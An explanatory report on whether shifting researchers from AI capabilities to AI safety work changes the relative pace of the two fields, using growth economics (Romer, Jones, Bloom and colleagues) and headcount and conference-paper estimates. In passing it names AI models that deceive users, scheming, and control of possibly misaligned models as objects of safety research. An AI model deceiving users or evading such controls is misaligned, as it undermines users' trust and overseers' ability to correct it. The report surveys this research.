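# Whether moving researchers between AI capabilities and AI safety changes their relative pace

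## What would it mean to change the relative pace of AI capabilities and AI safety?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) researchers do capabilities research, which means they try to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. A much smaller group does safety research, which is technical work whose main effect is to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ both kinds of researcher, and some people switch between the two kinds of work.

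Many people who worry about AI fear that systems will become powerful before anyone knows how to keep them safe. Some try to prevent this by urging capabilities researchers to switch to safety, or by training newcomers for safety work. Whether this helps depends on how changes in each field's headcount affect the relative pace, which is the rate of safety progress divided by the rate of capabilities progress.

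### The two kinds of research

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that splits its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the paper, capabilities research means training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. Examples include training a new model to write programs its predecessor could not, and finding a way to train an equally good model on half the chips.

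Under safety, Gan lists alignment, testing and interpretability. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers want, and interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Safety research includes tracing which internal computations make a model give a false answer, and changing a model's training so that it stops deceiving its users. Alignment is only part of the field, since engineers can also make harm less likely without changing a model's goals, by restricting what a misbehaving model could reach on a company's network.

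Both definitions classify work by its main effect, whatever the job title or motive, which makes some work hard to classify. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a plan that OpenAI announced in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and use it to align more powerful systems. (OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.) The plan's purpose was safety, but someone must first build a system that capable, and such a system could probably do a good deal of capabilities research too. The main effect of building it therefore depends on what its owners later ask it to do.

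### Differential technological development

The argument for changing the relative pace of technologies is older than today's AI companies. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term in its title to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and little surveillance. An imperfectly enforced ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. On this view, people can still influence how fast each technology arrives and perhaps in what order, so they should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and hasten beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means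 promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons.

Bostrom turned the idea into a principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) quotes the principle in an outline of the book's arguments. Bostrom's later version focuses on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent loss. According to the principle, people should slow technologies that raise this risk and speed up those that lower it.

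Dates matter less here than one might expect. Suppose every line of research ran twice as fast. The same discoveries would come in the same order, in half the time, and humanity would meet each danger with the same preparation. Bostrom's book uses such a "universal accelerator" to show why only differences in speed can change the outcome. A little notation makes the point exact. Let S be the stock of safety knowledge and C the level of capability. The safety knowledge in hand when capability reaches some dangerous level C* is then

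$$S(C^*) = S_0 + \int_{C_0}^{C^*} \frac{dS/dt}{dC/dt}\, dC$$

where S₀ and C₀ are today's values. The fraction inside the integral is the relative pace. If it runs 10 percent higher all the way, the world arrives at C* having added 10 percent more safety knowledge than it otherwise would have, whether the journey takes three years or thirty.

In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would, without protection, carry a monthly chance of catastrophe about 57 times a regulator's limit. Safety research must therefore halve that chance about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory uses all of its computing power for safety, so reaching the limit takes at least 17.2 months. A laboratory at full speed reaches the same model in 18 months, but it uses half of its computing power for capabilities research and only 5 percent for safety. These inputs are unmeasured judgments from the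 AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Even with different numbers, protection would have to be ready by the time the model is.

Slowing capabilities and speeding up safety both raise safety's relative pace, but they are not equally good. *Superintelligence* separates dangers that build up over time from dangers that come with each step forward, and Gan applies the distinction to AI. A deployed model has more chances to do harm the longer it is in use, so slower progress means more months of exposure at each level of capability. Faster safety research does not add to this exposure. Slowing down still has support in the industry. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes the wish to "buy time" for protective measures as widespread among leading AI laboratories.

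Nielsen objects to the principle because people cannot agree on which technologies are protective. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's missile shield programme, though apparently defensive, would make an American first strike more likely. The most awkward case is Bostrom's own 2002 paper, which lists superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth hastening because it would help against dangerous nanotechnology. On that view, capabilities research was protective. Nielsen suspects that few people would say so now, and wonders whether such judgments simply follow whichever danger the public is discussing. By 2014 Bostrom gave strong weight to superintelligence arriving later, which would leave more time to work out how to control it.

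Betz sets out an argument for starting capabilities work early. The premises are that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and that an effort that starts earlier takes longer to finish because it starts from a lower base. An early start would therefore give society more time for serious preparation. This argument was stronger before the large effort began. Now that the effort has long been under way, more speed shortens the time left to prepare.

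### The capability frontier and the safety range

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses a simple model in which the goal is to keep each developer's capability frontier within its safety range. The capability frontier is the most powerful systems the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely.

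Safety progress extends the safe range, risk evaluation shows where that range ends and how close the frontier is to it, and capability restraint holds the frontier back when it would otherwise go past the end. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers can melt the slime harmlessly with a heat-lamp (safety progress), look ahead with a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and stand still until the way is clear (restraint). Safety research in the sense used here covers safety progress and the technical part of risk evaluation, and Carlsmith grants that these two overlap.

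The picture also includes the starting point, which a ratio of speeds leaves out. If a developer's range extends far beyond its frontier, safety work can be slow for a while without the frontier leaving the range. Once the frontier is outside, safety has to progress faster than capabilities for some time to bring it back within range. There are also many developers, each with its own frontier and range. If a researcher quits the most careful company, average capabilities progress slows a little, but another developer's frontier may be the one that most needed to slow down.

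### Four ways in which people move

Calls to "get more people into safety" run together several different events, which have different effects on the fraction.

| What happens | Safety headcount | Capabilities headcount | What this first count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capabilities researcher moves to safety | Up by one | Down by one | The old employer may fill the vacancy; the researcher has a new subject to learn |
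| A newcomer joins safety | Up by one | No change | The newcomer might otherwise have gone into capabilities research |
| A capabilities researcher leaves AI | No change | Down by one | The old employer may fill the vacancy |
| A laboratory reassigns its own staff | Up | Down | The laboratory can move computing power along with the people, or hire to refill the old team |

Carlsmith counts limits on a developer's talent as one form of capability restraint. By that definition, a capabilities researcher who leaves AI adds a little restraint, a newcomer to safety adds safety progress, and someone who switches from capabilities to safety does some of both. Suppose a group of switchers raises the pace of safety research by 2 percent and lowers the pace of capabilities research by 1 percent. The pace of safety relative to capabilities then rises by about 3 percent (1.02/0.99). It would have risen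 by 2 percent if equally skilled newcomers had joined safety instead, and by about 1 percent if the same capabilities researchers had left AI. The real percentages depend heavily on how large each field already is.

Reassignment inside a laboratory can move more than people, because the employer makes the decision and also owns the chips. A manager who moves twenty people to safety can move computing power with them, whereas a researcher who resigns to join a small safety group leaves the chips with the old employer. Gan's model has no researchers, and the laboratory instead divides computing power, which Gan calls its main input, between capabilities and safety.

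Leaving AI might not change the relative pace at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race to build human-level AI, describe its supporters' argument that alignment research may advance mostly because frontier AI does. Stronger models are more useful for safety researchers to study, since results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and they can also do some of the research themselves. If safety progress followed the frontier in exact proportion, every slowdown in capabilities would slow safety equally and the fraction would not change. That assumption is extreme, but a weaker dependence would still reduce the benefit of slowing capabilities, while leaving a good part of the benefit of adding people to safety.

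### Elasticity, and why people are not the same as progress

Economists measure how strongly an outcome responds to an input by its elasticity, the percentage change in the outcome when the input rises by 1 percent and everything else stays fixed. Suppose a restaurant with fifty cooks hires one more, a 2 percent increase, without adding a stove. If the kitchen then produces 1 percent more meals an hour, the elasticity of meals with respect to cooks is 0.5. An elasticity of 1 would mean that meals rise by the same percentage as cooks, and an elasticity of 0 would mean that the extra cook adds no meals.

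When the elasticity is constant, multiplying the input by k multiplies the outcome by k raised to the power of the elasticity. Gan uses this rule for computing power. With an elasticity of 1/2, four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, because the square root of four is two. The researcher elasticity is the percentage change in a field's pace when its number of researchers rises by one percent and its computing power stays fixed. Safety and capabilities research each have their own researcher elasticity, and the two may differ.

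Increasing a field's share of researchers therefore may not increase its share of progress by as much. Suppose safety research doubles its headcount while capabilities research stays the same size. If the researcher elasticity of safety is 0.4, the pace of safety research rises by about 32 percent, since 2^0.4 ≈ 1.32.

The elasticity, and how much of the effect it predicts occurs in practice, depend on several conditions. New researchers may repeat what others are already doing. They may lack the computing power to test their ideas, or have to wait for results that can't be sped up. Some of the skills of those who switch don't carry over to the new field, and their old employers may replace them. Results from one field can also speed up the other. AI agents now do part of the research in both fields, which changes what one more person adds.

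### Progress has no agreed unit

The most serious doubt about this question is whether anyone can measure how fast either field is moving. Gan states that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, and proposes halvings of the monthly chance of catastrophe as a unit. That unit is sensible for a model, but no one can observe the chance of catastrophe, so no one can tell when it has halved. Capability is only somewhat easier to measure. Gan's index runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and where a system falls in between is partly a matter of convention. Carlsmith concedes in footnotes that capability has many dimensions and that safety is not a yes-or-no property.

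How much the pace changes can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a safety field halves the danger once a year, and extra researchers let it do so twice a year. The pace has doubled if it is measured in halvings per year. But the share of the original danger removed in the first year has risen only from 50 percent to 75 percent, an increase of half.

The choice of scale is less of a problem for small changes over short periods. If two scales rank all states of the field in the same order and convert smoothly into each other, the conversion rate at a given moment is the same with or without the extra researchers, so it cancels out of the percentage change in pace. One can therefore ask by what percentage ten more people would change the pace this month without choosing between the two scales. However, a statement such as "safety is moving at half the speed of capabilities" still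 depends on the units.

The cancellation fails when people disagree about the ranking itself. One group of researchers may learn to read a model's internal workings while another builds better tests for deception, and there is no common measure for comparing the two results. Their value also depends on systems not yet built. If a method works on every current model but fails on the next generation, people will have counted it as progress for years.

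## How does a field's pace depend on the number of people in it?

Economists have long studied how the number of researchers affects the growth of whole economies, because they think living standards in rich countries rise largely through new ideas, and that more researchers find more ideas. They usually use the knowledge production function, an equation that gives a field's rate of progress from its research effort and existing knowledge. They have fitted it to computer chips, crops and entire countries, and their estimates may not hold for AI. The equation is still useful because it separates how much faster a field moves just after people join from how much further ahead it is twenty years later.

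### Building the equation

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers:

$$\text{growth rate} = \theta \cdot L$$

Here L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant that converts researchers into growth. If a thousand researchers improve a technology by 2 percent a year, two thousand can improve it by 4 percent a year indefinitely. Romer chose this form partly for convenience. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of growth theory, quotes his warning that exponential growth here "is more like an assumption than a result of the model".

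*R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicts the simple proportion. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million in 1987, so by Romer's equation growth should have risen about fivefold, but nothing like that happened. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) found that American income per person grew 1.95 percent a year from 1950 to 1994, only slightly faster than the 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929.

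Jones's solution was to add two exponents. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives a version that is easy to read. With the constant θ put back in, it is

$$\text{growth rate} = \theta \cdot L^{\lambda} \cdot A^{-\beta}$$

A is the level the field has reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip or bushels of corn per acre, and the growth rate is the percentage by which A rises in a year. L now stands for research effort, including equipment as well as people. The duplication exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the current pace rises with effort. The depletion exponent β (beta) determines how fast further progress gets harder as the field advances. When λ = 1 and β = 0, the equation reduces to Romer's.

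If λ is 1, a field with 10 percent more effort moves 10 percent faster. If λ is 0.75, it moves 7.4 percent faster, and if λ is 0.5, only 4.9 percent. With λ = 0.5, one more researcher adds half as much to the field's pace as the average researcher already there. The usual reason for a value below 1 is that researchers repeat each other's work. For example, two companies racing for the same patent may run much the same experiments and produce only one invention between them. λ could also be above 1 if researchers make each other more productive.

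β depends on how much past discoveries help or hinder later ones. They help by giving researchers better instruments and theories. They also make further progress harder, because people tend to make the easiest discoveries first, newcomers must study longer to reach the edge of what is known, and a new drug is worth selling only if it improves on the drugs doctors already have. When β is positive, each further *percentage* improvement takes more effort than the last. When β = 1, each further *unit* takes the same effort, so going from 1,000 units to 1,001 takes as much work as going from 100 to 101 did. Each unit takes less effort than the last if β is between 0 and 1, and more if β is above 1.

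λ is not quite the same as the researcher elasticity, which holds a field's computing power fixed. λ applies when people and equipment grow together. If newcomers have to share the existing equipment, research effort rises by less than the headcount does, and the researcher elasticity is smaller than λ. How much smaller it is in AI depends on how far computing power limits the work.

### A temporary gain in pace and a lasting gain in level

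Suppose a field becomes and stays 10 percent larger than it would have been. With λ = 1, its pace immediately rises by 10 percent. But it also reaches harder problems sooner, which gradually bring its growth rate back to what it would have been without the newcomers. The level A stays above its old path because the field keeps the lead it built up while growing faster.

The equation shows how large that lead becomes. Assume that research effort was already growing steadily, so that the field had a constant growth rate g. Once growth has returned to g, rearranging the equation gives

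$$A = \left(\frac{\theta}{g}\right)^{1/\beta} L^{\lambda/\beta}$$

A lasting rise in effort therefore multiplies the level by (new L / old L)^(λ/β). Jones reports a β of about 3 for the American economy. With β = 3.1 and λ = 1, 10 percent more researchers and a matching increase in equipment raise the level by about 3 percent (1.1^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.03). The gain would be 10 percent with β = 1, and 61 percent with β = 0.2, Jones's figure for computer chips (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

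β also affects how long the faster pace lasts. In an example from Jones, an economy's technology grows by 1 percent a year in the long run, but a jump in research has raised that to 2 percent. Half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years if β = 3, and after 203 years if β = 0.2. But a field that grows faster uses up its opportunities sooner, and chip density has grown by about 35 percent a year. For a small boost, half of the extra pace is gone after roughly 0.69/(βg) years, which is about 22 years for the economy and about 10 for chips, despite their low β.

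The table follows both cases after a permanent 10 percent rise in research effort, with λ = 1.

| | Whole economy (β = 3.1, growth 1% a year) | Chip density (β = 0.2, growth 35% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in pace at the start | 10% | 10% |
| Gain in pace after 10 years | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| Gain in pace after 20 years | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| Gain in level after 10 years | 0.9% | 28% |
| Gain in level after 20 years | 1.5% | 44% |
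| Gain in level in the long run | 3.1% | 61% |

In a field that grows steadily, βg equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, so the extra pace fades fastest in the fields that are growing fastest. If a field's effort grows by 50 percent a year and λ is 1, a one-off 10 percent addition loses half its effect on pace in under two years.

If AI capability reaches a dangerous level soon, before much of the extra pace has faded, a 10 percent larger safety field will have added close to 10 percent more knowledge by then (with λ = 1), and β hardly matters. If it happens much later, the gain from the extra people depends on the ratio λ/β. They also have to stay for the field to keep its lead. If they leave after a few years, the lead shrinks, because they have already made some of the easier discoveries, leaving harder problems for those who remain.

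A temporary gain in pace can still last a long time. By Jones's accounting, American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1950s, and a rising share of people in research contributed about 0.7 percentage points of that. That share cannot rise forever, but it has raised growth for more than half a century. Population growth, the only source of growth that can continue indefinitely in this model, contributed 0.3 points.

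### How economists measured the decline

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate. It found that doubling the density of computer chips about every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the 2017 working paper version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is how many such people the money could have hired. Spending on machines and materials counts too, converted into people at the same rate. A less talented researcher on lower pay counts as less than one. Research productivity is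 the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers.

The estimate of research effort on chips combines the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, including some, such as Fairchild, that have since faded. Leaving out the early leaders would have made the rise in effort look larger than it was. Effort rose eightfold from 1971 to 2014 by the narrowest count of relevant spending and 26-fold by the broadest. The working paper's results for other fields vary widely.

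| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
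| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| 469 listed firms, sales | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold |

The crop figures count only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity falls more slowly for corn, soybeans and wheat, and rises 1.3 percent a year for cotton, the only increase in their summary.

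For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of published clinical trials, and results by the years of life saved through falling death rates. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, this had fallen to just over one. But cancer research became considerably more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder. AI safety is a young field and could still be in the phase where ideas are getting easier to find. If so, its β would be negative for now, and early progress would speed up later progress.

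The company data cover more of the economy but are less precise. Bloom and colleagues treat growth in a company's sales, employment or market value as a sign of new ideas, and they leave out decades in which the company shrank. Research productivity fell in about 88 percent of the companies they followed across three decades.

### What one more researcher still adds

Adding researchers made chip density grow much faster than it otherwise would have, even though research productivity fell 18-fold. Growth is productivity multiplied by researcher numbers, and chip density kept growing at 35 percent a year because the number of researchers rose 18-fold. If the firms had held their research effort at its 1971 level, then with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, growth would have slowed to about 9 percent a year by 2014. Chip density would have risen about a thousandfold over the period, instead of about three-million-fold.

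Productivity here is an average over the whole field, compared across decades. A new researcher's effect is the difference between the field's pace with and without that person at a given moment. In 2014, 1 percent more research effort would have raised the growth of chip density by λ percent, just as in 1971. But each researcher contributed far less in absolute terms in 2014, because it took 18 times as many people to sustain the same pace.

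Economists can't determine λ from steady historical growth alone. When a field's effort grows at a steady rate n and its level at a steady rate g, the equation requires that g = λn/β. Economists can observe g and n, so they can calculate the ratio λ/β but neither exponent separately. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and calculate β from there. Assuming that λ is 0.5 would give a β half as large from the same data. Under either assumption, 10 percent more effort eventually raises the level of the American economy's technology by about 3 percent. But the pace would at first rise by 10 percent if λ is 1, and by 4.9 percent if λ is 0.5.

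Bloom and colleagues give several reasons for setting λ to 1. Their measure already gives less weight to less talented researchers, a lower λ would reduce the decline in productivity without removing it, and economists have not agreed on another value. They also expect λ to be lower in the short run. If a field doubled its research within a year, people would probably duplicate each other's work, whereas a field that grows slowly has time to spread people across separate problems. This matters for AI safety because proposals often involve adding many people quickly. Sudden gains or losses of researchers in a field are better evidence on λ than these long trends.

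### Disputes about the cause

DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, accepted that ideas are getting harder to find when the number of researchers is compared with percentage growth, as Bloom and colleagues do, but asked why that should be the benchmark. One could just as well count absolute improvements, which reverses the result for chips. In 2014, a unit of research effort added over 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip as it did in 1971.

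Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, calling their unit of ideas a convenient definition and saying that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The choice of unit matters less for the economy as a whole, where β is about 3, because a β well above 1 means that even absolute improvements have become harder. The choice also doesn't explain the results for medicine, where they counted approved drugs and years of life, not percentages. But DeLong's question does make it risky to compare β between fields. If engineers measured chips by the square of transistor density, the same history would give a β half as large, while λ and the time it takes for a gain in pace to fade would stay the same. Progress in AI has no agreed unit, so any published β for it depends on the scale used.

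Another objection is that research productivity may fall within each line of research but not overall, because people keep opening new lines. Steam power may have become harder to improve, for example, but engineers moved on to electricity. Bloom and colleagues answer that figures for the whole economy already include the new lines and still show a 41-fold decline in research productivity. They acknowledge that research opening new lines could be as productive as ever if nearly all of the added research went into improving existing products. They think this unlikely, and they know of no growth model that predicts it. But in a small field, λ could depend heavily on whether newcomers join existing projects or start new ones.

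Research productivity may also have declined for reasons other than ideas becoming harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may have shifted towards "defensive" research, meant to protect their market position. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate from American data for 1960 to 2021 that average ability among researchers fell by half as the research workforce expanded. After adjusting for ability, they find that research productivity declined half as much as earlier work had documented.

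Ekerdt and Wu cannot observe researchers' ability directly, so they infer it from earnings. In a 2024 draft, they found that researchers who left for other kinds of work had earned less than those who stayed. They assume that people who switch are closest to the dividing line between research and other work. If so, researchers near the line are less able than the average researcher, and an expanding workforce takes in more people like them. They attribute most of the fall in average ability to the growth of college education, which brought less able students into the pool from which employers hire researchers.

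Patents and test scores fit this account. In their 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu report that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Scientists and engineers in a survey begun in 1997 also had lower test scores than those in a similar survey begun in 1979, while other workers' scores did not show this drop. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the patent result might reflect inexperience. If newcomers must now learn more before they can contribute, recent inventors would look weaker early in their careers even if they were just as able.

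Bloom and colleagues expected their use of wages to account for differences in talent. They acknowledged that the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. If so, graduate pay understates the cost of hiring someone of constant ability, and dividing research spending by it overstates the number of effective researchers. They got similar results when they used income per person instead of graduate pay. But Ekerdt and Wu's plain count of researchers has grown about as much since 1960 as Bloom and colleagues' effective number, so the wage adjustment seems to have corrected for little of the decline in ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimate.

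If Ekerdt and Wu are right, β for the economy is smaller than it appears from the raw figures, and a lasting rise in effort, counted in people of constant ability, has a larger long-run effect. The drag from falling ability should also end once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce. For a single field, the ability of the people who join would then matter as well as their number. A safety field that grows by 10 percent by adding weaker researchers gains less than 10 percent in effort. One that recruits experienced capabilities researchers may not have this problem, though they still have to learn a new subject. The capabilities field may lose less than an average researcher's work with each departure, if those who leave resemble the lower-paid leavers in Ekerdt and Wu's data. That is uncertain, because those people were leaving research altogether, and someone who moves from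 capabilities to safety may be among the best in either field.

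## How large are the two fields, and what does moving people do to the ratio?

There are probably between ten and thirty capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. The range is wide because the large laboratories do not publish the split, so outsiders estimate it from team pages, job titles and papers. The ratio matters because a hundred people make up a much larger share of the safety field than of the capabilities field.

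### Counting safety researchers

The most direct way to measure the safety field is to list the organisations that do technical safety research and estimate the staff of each. For 2025 this gives roughly 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at about 70 organisations, where one FTE is one full-time worker or several part-timers who add up to one. A similar count gave about 300 for 2022, but part of the increase comes from a longer list of organisations.

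Many of the entries are guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. For example, the list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 FTEs, while a member of the center estimated 18. The list also omits several Chinese groups and academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. The true number in 2025 was therefore probably above 600.

Safety research has grown much faster when measured in papers. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, it grew from 9 accepted papers in 2019 (0.3 percent of the total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3 percent). The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. A language model identified the safety papers by sorting all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract.

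In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) applied the same method to ten conferences to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Safety's share there rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, close to the 6.1 percent at the three conferences that year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both classifications used DeepSeek models and similar definitions of safety. Silva also had a model from a different family reclassify a sample of the papers. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but only 85 percent on whether that was one of its main goals.

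Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers per year at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744, while the estimated number of FTEs only doubled. Most of the new papers come from people outside the dedicated organisations. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full text, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. A headcount of safety organisations therefore leaves out most of the people writing safety papers, although many of them may work on only one safety project. Counting conference papers also misses much of the dedicated organisations' work, since they often publish reports and blog posts instead.

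Authors per paper give a rough idea of how many people are involved. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics by 20,690 authors, about 3.2 per paper. At that rate, perhaps 2,400 people contributed to the 744 safety papers at leading conferences in 2025. Something like 600 people worked on safety full time at dedicated organisations, and some of them are also among those authors.

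The numbers also depend on the definition of safety. Silva counts work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and puts work on the reliability of narrower models in a separate class. An earlier classification, which covered some of the same conferences, included robustness and explainability and so found a larger safety field.

A stricter definition would make the field much smaller. In Silva's data, 72 percent of safety papers are about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers deal mainly with scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. But conference papers are a poor measure of this kind of work. In the 2025 headcount, three organisations that mainly test models for dangerous behaviour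 (the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research) had 100 FTEs between them.

### Counting capabilities researchers

The best starting point for the other side is the staff of the leading laboratories. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many of them work on safety. According to Mentat's short summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. Mentat notes that the column didn't define "safety", so the 373 may include policy staff and people who moderate users' activity on the models.

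The other 10,600 or so employees are not all capabilities researchers. The research group Epoch AI analyzed job postings and found that sales and related work made up 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles and 28 percent of OpenAI's, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. These figures cover open roles rather than current staff, but they suggest that a large and growing part of the workforce does no research. If we assume that half of the 10,600 do capabilities research, the four companies have about 5,300 capabilities researchers. This estimate leaves out Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese companies and all universities.

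An estimate based on papers is much higher. The three conferences accepted about 11,500 papers in 2025 that were not about safety. At 3.2 authors each, that makes about 37,000 people. Many of them are students, or work on theory and narrow applications that do little for frontier systems. A reasonable range is therefore 5,000 to 40,000 capabilities researchers, depending mostly on how directly someone must contribute to frontier systems to count.

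The lower figure may already be out of date. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. They warn that total staff is a poor guide to the number of researchers, and ask labs to publish figures that separate researchers from engineers and senior from junior staff.

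A fair comparison uses the same method for both fields.

| Measure | Safety | Everyone or everything else | Others per safety researcher or paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of four laboratories, March 2026 | 373 | 10,600 | 28 |
| The same, if half of the others do capabilities research | 373 | 5,300 | 14 |
| Papers at three conferences, 2026 | 999 | 10,980 | 11 |
| Papers at ten conferences, 2025 (Silva) | 1,282 | 18,878 | 15 |

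The paper counts probably make safety look larger than it is. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, had a language model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share had been rising at OpenAI, rising more slowly at DeepMind, and falling at Anthropic. One commenter objected that frontier laboratories rarely publish the research that improves their best models, while many still publish safety work. Another pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke had not included. Finke accepted that correction and had already warned that a blog post represents different amounts of work at different companies.

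Secrecy could explain part of the rise in safety's share of conference papers, since that share grows if laboratories stop submitting their capabilities work, even if nobody changes field. Headcounts don't show a similar rise. Safety FTEs roughly doubled in the three years to 2025, while the laboratories' total staff at least doubled every year.

### OpenAI's merged teams

Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked there on the safety of human-level AI, about 16 remained by August 2024. The 2025 headcount of safety organisations lists 15 FTEs at OpenAI, while Mentat gives about 200 safety staff in 2026. Hiring alone is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold increase in about a year. Kokotajlo's figures and the 2025 headcount seem to cover only research on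 the most advanced systems, and Mentat's figure probably covers everyone with a safety job.

In July 2026 a reorganisation at OpenAI made it harder to separate safety researchers from capabilities researchers. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which the company's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, as Vice President of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Glaese was also the company's head of alignment, according to Gizmodo, so the merger did not simply hand safety to someone from the capabilities side.

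Outsiders disagree about which teams still exist. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A merger like this doesn't change anyone's work at first. A researcher who trains models to follow instructions more reliably, which makes them both safer and more useful, does the same job under either manager. But someone who counts researchers by department can no longer tell which ones work on safety. A manager in charge of both kinds of work can also move people between them without outsiders seeing any change. The only sound way to count researchers is by the main effect of each person's work, which requires knowing what each person does.

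### From headcounts to relative pace

Rough counts are enough to compare how different moves change the relative pace. If both fields progress at a constant pace, the safety knowledge added by the time capability becomes dangerous changes in the same proportion as the relative pace.

Let L_s be the number of safety researchers and L_c the number of capabilities researchers. Their researcher elasticities, which hold computing power fixed, are a_s and a_c. If m people move from capabilities to safety, the relative pace R changes by the factor

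$$\frac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{old}}} = \frac{(1 + m/L_s)^{a_s}}{(1 - m/L_c)^{a_c}}$$

The top of the fraction is the speed-up in safety and the bottom is the slowdown in capabilities. When m is small compared with both fields, taking logarithms turns this into a simple sum:

$$\Delta \ln R \approx a_s \frac{m}{L_s} + a_c \frac{m}{L_c}$$

For small changes, the change in the logarithm nearly equals the percentage change divided by 100. Each term is an elasticity multiplied by the movers' share of one field.

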